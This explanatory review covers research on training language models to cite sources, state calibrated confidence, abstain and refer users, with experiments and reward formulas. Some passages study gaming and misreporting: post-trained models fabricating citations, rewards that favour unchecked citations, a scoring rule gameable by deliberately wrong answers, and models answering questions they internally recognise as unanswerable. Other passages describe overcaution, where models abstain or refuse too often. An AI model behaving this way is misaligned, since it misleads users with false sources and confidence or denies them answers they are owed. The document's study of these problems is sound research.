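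A referral can also take the place of information. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, one case described binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one medicine, lisdexamfetamine. When the models were asked an open question about what they would recommend, they named the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. Almost all the answers to patients advised seeing a professional, but most didn't name the treatment the patient might want to discuss. When the question was specifically about medicines, 79% of answers to patients named the drug, so the models could provide this information but usually left it out when asked the open question.

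Patients can't prescribe the drug themselves, and a clinician is better placed to judge whether it is suitable. That supports leaving out the dose, as the models nearly always did for patients and relatives, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the drug's name.

Clarifying questions also have drawbacks. They delay the answer, annoy people whose request was clear, and can lead users to reveal private details that the assistant didn't need.

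But the people with the fewest alternatives can also lose the most when a needed referral is missing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a conversation in which ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. A family that can afford only one trip to a clinic needs to know when that trip is worth making. An assistant can help by explaining what to do at home and which signs mean the child must go to the clinic. Ending every answer with "consult a professional" makes the urgent cases harder to recognize.

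## Can models be trained to cite what they draw on?

An assistant can write "See a doctor" without relying on any particular document, but a citation has to name one. If a user pasted the document in or a search tool retrieved it, the model can copy the reference from its context, and developers can already train models to do this fairly well. If the model saw the document only in pretraining, it has to produce the reference from its weights. This is much harder to train, and the most promising methods start before post-training.

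### Citing a text in the context

Early systems depended on human judgments. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) used human feedback to train a model to answer questions from pages it found with a web browser. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, which wrote its evidence in a special format so that a program could check every quotation word for word against its source. People rated whether the quotation supported the answer, and a reward model learned from their ratings. GopherCite used the reward model to choose between answers, guide reinforcement learning and decide when to abstain.

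Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a training signal that needs no human ratings. They number the sentences in the context, and the model follows each statement with the numbers of the sentences that support it. To score a citation, they change the context and measure how likely the model would then be to make the same statement. If *r* is the statement, *C* the whole context and *E* the cited sentences, the score has two parts:

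- **Necessity** is log P(*r* | *C*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*). It is high if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely.
- **Sufficiency** is log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C*). It is high if the statement remains likely when the model has only the cited sentences.

When the two are added, P(*r* | *C*) cancels out:

reward = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

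Suppose a model with the espresso machine's manual in its context writes "Don't use vinegar" and cites the sentence that rules vinegar out. If the statement's probability is 50% given that sentence alone and 5% given the rest of the manual, the reward is log 10, or about 2.3. If the model cites a sentence about rinsing, the two probabilities might be reversed, making the reward −2.3. But if the model would advise against vinegar even without the manual, both probabilities are high and every citation earns a reward close to zero.

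This reward comes closer to measuring citation faithfulness than a check on whether the source supports the statement. However, it only helps choose a citation for a statement the model has already written, so it doesn't teach the model to base its statements on the text. Models can cite a passage without using it, as *Cited but Unused* (2026) showed by altering facts in the supplied passages. A model that gave the original fact must have answered from memory, yet in the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these answers cited a passage that said something different.

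To use the reward in training, Chuang and colleagues had a model propose ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest score. They then used a variant of DPO to train the model on pairs of answers that made identical statements, where the preferred answer had the better citations. Because the better citations tended to be longer, the model could have learned just to cite more text. The team prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to rejected citations that were shorter than the preferred ones.

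They tested the method on LongBench-Cite, a set of five tasks that involve answering questions about long texts or summarizing them. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported each statement and whether each citation was relevant, and the benchmark combines the two into a score out of 100. These are the average scores for versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Citation score |
|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model, shown one example | 19.7 |
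| SFT on LongCite-45K, a set of answers with citations | 73.8 |
| The same, with SelfCite's preference training | 77.9 |
| The same, also choosing the best of ten citations for each statement | 79.1 |

By far the largest difference is between the first two rows. The training data for those two models differed in many ways, and the first model may have struggled with the citation format, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But SFT on answers that include references can evidently teach a small model to cite a supplied text. The resulting model did better than GPT-4o, which scored 65.6 when shown one example.

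More recent methods also reward citation during reinforcement learning. *REFACT* (2026) starts with supervised fine-tuning and then rewards a model for restating facts from the source that are sufficient to answer the question. *MCite-RL* (2026) suggests that a citation reward is necessary. In a comparison model rewarded only for right answers, citation precision (the share of citations that are correct) rose slightly and soon levelled off.

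*ATTRICITE* (2026) prevents invented references by letting its model cite only papers it has retrieved, though the model can still choose the wrong one. Given a passage from a scientific paper with a citation missing, the model searches for the missing source and chooses from the papers it finds. It earns a reward only if it picks the one the passage's author cited.

A model also has to judge which statements need a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that models chose sentences labelled "Citation needed" on Wikipedia up to 27.4% more often than people did. They chose sentences containing numbers less often than people did, by up to 22.6%, although people particularly want sources for those. The paper attributes the preference for the labelled sentences to training data. If so, models learn from their training text when to cite,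 as the claim about trimmed answers assumes.

### Tying facts to documents

Ordinary pretraining gives a model no reliable way to tell where it learned a fact. Researchers can't easily trace a model's knowledge to particular training documents either, and *NanoKnow* (2026) describes this as an open research question. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the problem by giving every training document an identifier that the model could learn along with the document's contents.

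They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a base model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100,000 short documents about invented people. One document gave facts about four people, including that Lora Johnston worked at Microsoft Teams. Its identifier was "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first three letters of each person's surname. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from copies of that document with the sentences shuffled.

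The team then used instruction tuning to teach the model to answer a question and give the source's identifier. The training questions covered only half of the documents, and the main test used the other half. To cite those documents correctly, the model needed to have linked their facts to their identifiers during pretraining, because instruction tuning had taught it only how to report such links.

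The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared only at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the right source. Khalifa and colleagues think an identifier at the end becomes linked to the document as a whole, while each question is about a single fact.

Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. On the documents left out of instruction tuning, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those correct answers, so it got both right about 42% of the time. But the repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The team got reasonable results with a single identifier at the end of each document by training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this made the answers longer.

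These documents were much simpler than real ones, with one fact per sentence and a fixed wording for each type of fact. The team also restricted the model to identifiers that existed, so the experiment couldn't show how often the model would have invented one.

### Real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cite Pretrain*, tested the idea on about 390 million tokens of more realistic text. Their corpus contains Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents that the models couldn't have seen before. Each document's title is its identifier. The benchmark has a set of questions for each kind of document, such as questions from the Reddit dataset ELI5 for the web pages.

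They compared two ways of teaching the titles. Passive indexing adds the title after each chunk of a document and relies on the model to connect the two. Active indexing also trains the model on exercises written by other language models. Some exercises are questions about the contents of a named document, such as when the White House was built according to the document "White House". Others are questions that draw on several documents, paired with answers that cite a title after each statement. The exercises totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus.

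Every model then had the same instruction tuning, on 1,000 examples with citations from each of five datasets. The table shows citation precision, in percent, for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, instruction tuning only | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 3B, passive indexing | 17.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
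| 3B, active indexing | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| 7B, instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7B, passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 7B, active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| 14B, instruction tuning only | 25.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 14B, passive indexing | 27.1 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 14B, active indexing | 40.9 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

The rows for instruction tuning only are the closest available test of putting references back into SFT answers and changing nothing else. These models learned from thousands of answers that named their sources, but most of their own citations were wrong. They couldn't have known to cite the fictional documents, which they had never seen. The scientific papers are a fairer test, although the models may not have seen all of those either. The 7B model's answers about them scored 65.9 out of 100 for accuracy, but fewer than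 1% of its citations were right.

Wikipedia is easier because an article's title usually names its subject, so a model can often guess the title from the answer. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily cite better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, shown three examples, scored 93.0 for accuracy on the scientific papers but cited none of them correctly. It was at a disadvantage, though, because the team could restrict only the other models to titles in the corpus.

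Increasing the model's size from 7B to 14B improved citations in all four columns after active indexing. After instruction tuning alone, the larger size helped only with Wikipedia. Adding more exercises also helped, and results were still improving when the exercises reached 16 times the size of the original text.

Simply repeating the documents and titles didn't have this effect. In one comparison on the fictional documents, extra passes through the data raised the 7B model's success at naming a document from its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its success at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. The model needs practice in citing titles as well as in remembering which text each one belongs to.

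### The cost of an index

Instruction tuning can teach a model to report links between facts and their sources, but its examples cover far too few documents to create all those links, so both teams changed pretraining. They continued training an existing base model. A developer using this approach wouldn't have to start from scratch, but would have to train on every document the model should cite.

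For the 7B model, passive indexing took 43 hours on one Nvidia H200 AI chip, and active indexing took 320. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as many as this corpus contained. At the same rate, active indexing on that many tokens would require about 42 trillion tokens of exercises and nearly five million chip-hours for a 7B model, not counting the work of writing the exercises. Repeating an identifier after every sentence, at the rate Khalifa and colleagues reported, would add 4.7 trillion tokens.

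Khalifa and colleagues suggest reducing the work by indexing only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would take far less work, but the model still couldn't cite a source outside that index, such as the manual for an unusual espresso machine.

Even a full index wouldn't guarantee that a model cites what it drew on. In the experiment with invented people, each fact had a single source, but the fact that vinegar dissolves limescale must appear on thousands of web pages. A model could cite a page that supports the statement even if it learned the fact mainly from other pages.

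Retrieval avoids most of this training computation but requires more computation per answer. Huang and colleagues estimate that a standard retrieval method needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question. On questions about the fictional documents, their model with active indexing answered 31.9% correctly from memory. A system with retrieval answered 62.2% correctly when the search results were good and 19.8% when they were mostly poor. A system that tried retrieval first and could fall back on memory scored 62.5% and 32.9% in those two cases. Citing from memory therefore looks more useful as a backup for search than as a replacement.

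Pretraining could also teach a model to look things up instead of remembering where it learned them. *Search From the Start* (2026) inserts search queries and the evidence they retrieve into ordinary pretraining documents. A large model marked places in 10,000 Wikipedia documents where a search would help, such as just before a name, date or quantity. A smaller model learned from these examples and annotated the rest of the corpus. The annotated documents give the base model many examples of consulting a source before stating a fact, which forum answers without their references don't provide.

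### When more citations win votes

Preference training can undo good citation habits if the people or models comparing answers reward them for looking sourced. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected evidence of this from a public website where users asked two anonymous assistants with web search the same question and could vote for the better answer. Over seven weeks in early 2025, they gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from users in 136 countries.

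They then estimated how features of an answer were related to its chance of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so if two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's normalized scale would have about a 55% chance of winning.

For roughly 800 conversations, an automated system also checked whether each cited page supported the statement it was attached to. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users favored both almost equally. Citations that contradicted the statement had no significant effect. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to score irrelevant citations about as highly as supporting ones.

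It could also learn to prefer certain kinds of source. Answers tended to win more votes when they cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and fewer when they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for questions about recent events.

These are correlations, and the votes may partly reflect other qualities of the answers. For example, users also preferred longer answers, which have more room for citations. Three experts who reviewed 100 comparisons agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

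Researchers judging scientific answers showed a different preference. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where the judges had access to the cited papers. After controlling for length and content, they found that increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. A wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, people also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The judges, questions and analyses all differed from those in Search Arena, so expertise may not be the only reason for the contrast.

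Developers often use language models as judges because they are cheaper than experts. Hou and colleagues tested four, none of which could open the sources. Unlike people, the models didn't strongly penalize mismatched references. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made them 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping web addresses between references, so that each link led to the wrong paper, made them only 2.0 to 4.0 points less likely to prefer it. Training on the judgments of models like these would do little to make an assistant provide correct links.

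### Would restoring the references be enough?

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, followed citations through post-training in models without search. The study put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research to the base model and each later version. A third of the questions concerned works that didn't exist. The table shows the share of answers with at least one citation, averaged over four kinds of prompt:

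| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| After SFT | 61.5% | 54.9% |
| After DPO | 79.8% | 76.1% |
| Final model | 80.3% | 76.3% |

This is strong evidence against the idea that post-training always makes models cite less. However, the questions were unusual because they asked about particular publications and cases. A model could cite often when answering them and still omit sources when someone asks how to descale an espresso machine. Base models are also poor at following requests, which limits the comparison.

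Many of the added citations were fabricated. Across the three series of models in the main analysis, the odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after SFT as in the base model, and 17 times as high after DPO. The final stage made no further difference. Asking the post-trained models for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated one from 34% to 74%, while asking only for a longer answer raised it to about 45%. These rates are uncertain because they depend on automated checks. A version of the analysis with fewer corrections gave 57% instead of 74%.

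Naboulsi asked whether rewards had taught the models to fabricate citations. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations such as their number, scored the final OLMo 2 model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. A reward that counts citations without checking them would therefore favour the model that fabricates more. But most of the increase happened during SFT, before preference training began, and Naboulsi concludes that rewards may have contributed but that this is unproven.

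The increase during SFT suggests that restoring references to training answers carries a risk. Like training on unfamiliar facts, training on references the model doesn't know could teach it to make them up, and references are often more obscure than the facts they support. *Cite Pretrain* supports this concern, as even the 14B model with instruction tuning alone got about three-quarters of its Wikipedia citations wrong, although it could cite only real titles.

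Putting references back into SFT answers is therefore unlikely to be enough for a model that has to cite particular documents from memory. It is much more likely to work if the developer also puts the document in the training example's context. With the espresso machine's manual there, "The manual rules out vinegar" teaches the model to name a source in its context. The results with LongCite-45K suggest that this kind of SFT works well even in a small model.

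Unlike a specific citation, a general referral such as "check your machine's manual" doesn't require the model to remember a title, and nearly every espresso machine has a manual. SFT might be enough to restore the habit of making such referrals without search or special pretraining, although none of these experiments tested it.

For specific references, a developer could check whether the base model can name the source when given the answer, much as Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts into known and unknown. The developer could keep the references the model can name and, for the others, either supply the documents or replace their titles with descriptions such as "the manufacturer's manual".

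## Can models be trained to hedge, abstain and refer when they should?

When a model lacks an answer and can't look it up, the best reply may be to hedge, say "I don't know" or refer the user to a better source. Most tests give no credit for any of these, so guessing raises a model's average score. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

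*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, so it ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

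### Making wrong answers cost more

Their remedy is to pick a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Suppose the model that can't identify the user's espresso machine has a 70% chance of being right if it recommends vinegar. With a penalty of 1 point, its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it should answer, but with a penalty of 3 points, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

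Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty, so that the same model can guess when there is none and abstain when it is large. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence on developers.

To show how scoring affects what developers adopt, they tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But without the safeguard, they all scored below zero at penalties of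 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

At least one prominent benchmark now penalizes guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero at its launch. It released a new version in October 2026 with results for 86 models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the test among its measures of factuality. This is only part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since the scoring of older benchmarks remains unchanged.

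Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves no category for a hedge such as "I would guess".

### Do models respond to the stated threshold?

A more serious objection is that a model may abstain often without weighing the stated threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, and others also told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average:

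| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the choice of "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more as the threshold rises from left to right. These models abstained about as often at 90% as at 50%, or slightly less. The added line had a much larger effect, but it made them abstain too often. Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right by taking the model's own judgment and correcting it using questions with known answers. A program that applied the 50% threshold to these estimates answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. With the added line, the models answered only 7%.

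Moon then trained an Olmo 3 model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, the model should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% compared with 31%). After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, answering 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when the line "Keep your reply to a few words" was added, both versions answered about 93% of the questions. The trained abstention might therefore not hold up across the varied wording of ordinary requests.

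The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so the problem may be smaller in stronger models. Moon's results are still a good reason to check both how many questions a model declines and which ones.

A developer can also put a fixed penalty into the reward and leave it out of the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this gives each model a single threshold. The earlier method Reinforced Hesitation therefore trained a separate model for each penalty. A model that states its confidence accurately is more flexible, because a user or a program can apply any threshold afterwards.

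### Correcting the reward for confidence

Preference training can discourage models from stating their confidence accurately, because reward models give higher rewards to answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding different confidence scores to copies of the same answer. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the answer.

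Their first remedy was to train the reward model further on answers with high and low confidence scores attached. If *R* is the reward, the new loss is:

−log σ(*R*(chosen, high) − *R*(chosen, low)) − log σ(*R*(rejected, low) − *R*(rejected, high))

Here σ is the same function as in DPO, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the reward model learns to give higher scores to high confidence in answers people chose and to low confidence in answers they rejected.

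The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The program removes the stated confidence *s*, a number from 0 to 1, and obtains a reward *r* for the answer alone. It then compares *r* with *m*, a running average of earlier rewards, and uses this adjusted reward:

*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

When the model states 90% confidence, the adjustment adds 0.8 if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

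Leng and colleagues tried both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using six sets of questions. Both methods led to lower calibration error than ordinary preference training, with similar or better accuracy. With the retrained reward model, Llama's calibration error on school mathematics problems was 6.44 points lower and its accuracy 2.73 points higher. Its rating on a general conversation test barely changed, from 8.00 to 8.05.

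These methods save the work of checking whether answers are true, but as a result they match the model's confidence to what people prefer. If raters chose a fluent but wrong answer, the model would learn to be confident in it.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tied confidence to correctness instead. Their method, RLCR, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states how likely that answer is to be right. Its reward is:

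*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalizes both confident errors and unnecessary doubt. A right answer with 90% confidence gets 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.81.

For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The model in the espresso example would receive an average reward of 0.49 by stating 70% confidence, but only 0.40 by claiming to be certain. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

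Some penalties for poor calibration lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model had to recognize when evidence was missing. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table gives accuracy and the calibration error of the stated confidence, in points:

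| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | Unfamiliar sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the base model's calibration error, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning increased it. But the remaining error of 21 points is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

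Changing the prompt alone did much less. Telling the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error was 9 points even without that analysis.

The results were similar after training on mathematics. On unfamiliar subjects, the calibration error was 45 points for the base model, 49 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25 after RLCR. Adding a short round of SFT on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR lowered the error further, to 18. But accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, perhaps because the SFT erased some of what the model had learned.

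RLCR is closely related to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging threshold-based rewards over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a reward of the same form as RLCR's. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends this to weighted averages and proves which of the resulting rewards a model can't increase by misstating its confidence. A developer could use such a reward to give more weight to high thresholds, which suit medical advice, for example.

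RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number in a set format. A product would still have to show users that number or turn it into words, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model hedges when nobody asks for its confidence.

### Training examples that admit ignorance

SFT can teach abstention more directly, by including questions the model should decline. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) say that current instruction datasets mostly teach models to give definite answers, which discourages them from admitting uncertainty. They describe an earlier method, R-Tuning, that trains a model to recognize the limits of its knowledge and say "I don't know".

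To use this approach, a developer has to find out which questions the model can't answer, usually by checking its answers against correct ones. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the model's own probabilities instead. It replaces low-confidence answers with "I'm not sure" and keeps the rest. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.73 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The method can therefore save labelling work, but it will teach a model to keep repeating errors it is confident about.

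Li and colleagues focused on questions about a supplied text. To create questions the text couldn't answer, they paired questions with passages about closely related events. For example, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage about the theory of it published in 1905. The right response is "Not Provided", even if the model could answer from its training.

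Researchers first trained models to label a passage as "Sufficient" or "Insufficient" for a question. This made the models better at spotting missing information but less willing to answer questions that the passage did cover. Training on ordinary question answering made them willing to answer again, but also less likely to refuse when information was missing. Every question in that training had an answer, so "Not Provided" was never the correct response, and the models could learn to ignore the instruction to write it.

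To solve this, the team added instructions that did affect every answer, such as a required tense, length or format. GPT-4 answered the questions and revised its answers until they met all the instructions, and the smaller models learned from records of these answers and revisions. With both stages, Llama2-7B improved by up to 34.7% on questions that the passage couldn't answer, and its overall score was 4.2% above GPT-4's.

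Attempts to repair trimmed forum answers could have side effects. Adding many examples of "I don't know" can make a model decline questions it could answer, as happened when Gekhman and colleagues replaced facts the model didn't know with that phrase. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned "I don't know" answers suggests that the examples have to use questions the model can't answer.

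### Do hedges match the model's own confidence?

A hedge is less drastic than a refusal, but it helps only if it appears on the right answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to test this. They asked a model the same question 20 more times and treated the share of replies that didn't contradict its original answer as its confidence *a*. Another model judged how decisive the original answer sounded, giving it a score *d* from 0 to 1. The answer's faithfulness is:

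1 − |*d* − *a*|

Suppose a model's answer is "Vinegar is fine" and 6 of the 20 further replies contradict it. The model's confidence is 0.7, but the answer's decisiveness is 1, so the score is 0.7. If the answer had been "Vinegar is probably fine" and the judge had rated its decisiveness at 0.7, the score would be 1.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues gave equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. When not asked to express uncertainty, the five GPT and Gemini models never hedged, so they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When they were asked, the best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4. Even then, the models often hedged when their answers were consistent and sounded certain when their answers varied.

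This measure compares how firmly a model words an answer with how consistently it gives that answer, but doesn't check whether the answer is true. A model that makes the same mistake 20 times gets the top score if it states it firmly. The models tested date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants.

A newer experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), found a closer match between confidence and abstention. GPT-4o could decline to answer but was given no threshold for doing so. Its confidence, calculated from its probabilities, was the best predictor of when it abstained, and it abstained about half the time when that confidence was 77%. GPT-4o evidently had a usable signal of its own uncertainty, but it had more trouble following a threshold it was given. Moon, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that it still abstained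 on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%.

### Does training to reason make abstention worse?

Some questions call for abstention no matter how much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or missing details. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, which the training covered.

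A model may recognize that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had an internal indication of this but failed to say so. The finding is more consistent with an incentive to always give an answer than with a simple lack of ability.

The RLCR results also suggest that the reward causes more of the problem than the reasoning does. Both versions of Qwen learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but the ordinary reward made one version's stated confidence less accurate on unfamiliar questions, while the RLCR reward made the other's more accurate. RLCR might not improve results on AbstentionBench, though, because a model can state low confidence and still answer a question that has no answer.

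Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could produce a model that always abstained.

### Teaching a model to ask

For many incomplete requests, a clarifying question is more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A grader who sees only the request and the reply can't tell that anything went wrong. Their scoring also treats a request for more context as a form of abstention, so it scores no higher than "I don't know".

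Training a model to ask therefore requires a reward that counts the answer it gives after the user replies. In the espresso example with a penalty of 3, recommending vinegar immediately was worth −0.2 points and abstaining was worth zero. Suppose the model asks which machine the user has, and the reply raises its chance of a right answer to 95%. The final answer is then worth 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 points on average. Even if the reward deducts 0.1 for the extra message, asking is worth 0.7, more than either alternative. If every machine needed the same treatment, asking would lose 0.1 points and gain nothing.

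Developers can simulate the user's next message to calculate such a reward. The simulated user should sometimes be impatient or unable to answer, because a model trained with perfectly cooperative users could learn to ask too many questions.

### Doubt without a better source

None of the training methods described in this section rewards a model for naming a better source. RLCR and the corrected reward models teach it to state its confidence as a number, and R-Tuning teaches it to say "I don't know". The response "Not Provided" is a little more informative because it means the supplied text lacks the answer, but it doesn't include where else to look. A model trained with RLCR might mention a missing document in its reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence.

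A small change to the scoring could reward referral. With a penalty of 3, answering is worth 4*p* − 3 points on average, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. If a useful referral earned 0.2 points, the model should answer when it is more than 80% likely to be right and otherwise refer the reader to a useful source. "I don't know" would then be the best reply only when the model had no such source to suggest.

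The grader would have to check that the source exists and is likely to contain the answer. Otherwise, the model could earn the 0.2 points by ending every difficult reply with "consult a professional". The physicians' scoring rules that OpenAI uses for health conversations come closest to such a check, because graders use them to assess whether a referral suits the case. Questions about espresso machines would need graders who know when the manual is the right place to look.

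A developer could try the same idea with fewer resources by using SFT. They could take the questions that R-Tuning would pair with "I don't know" and pair them instead with answers such as "I don't know whether vinegar is safe in your machine, but its manual should say". Comparing this model with an R-Tuning model on new questions would show whether it had learned to refer people to suitable sources or only to mention manuals more often.
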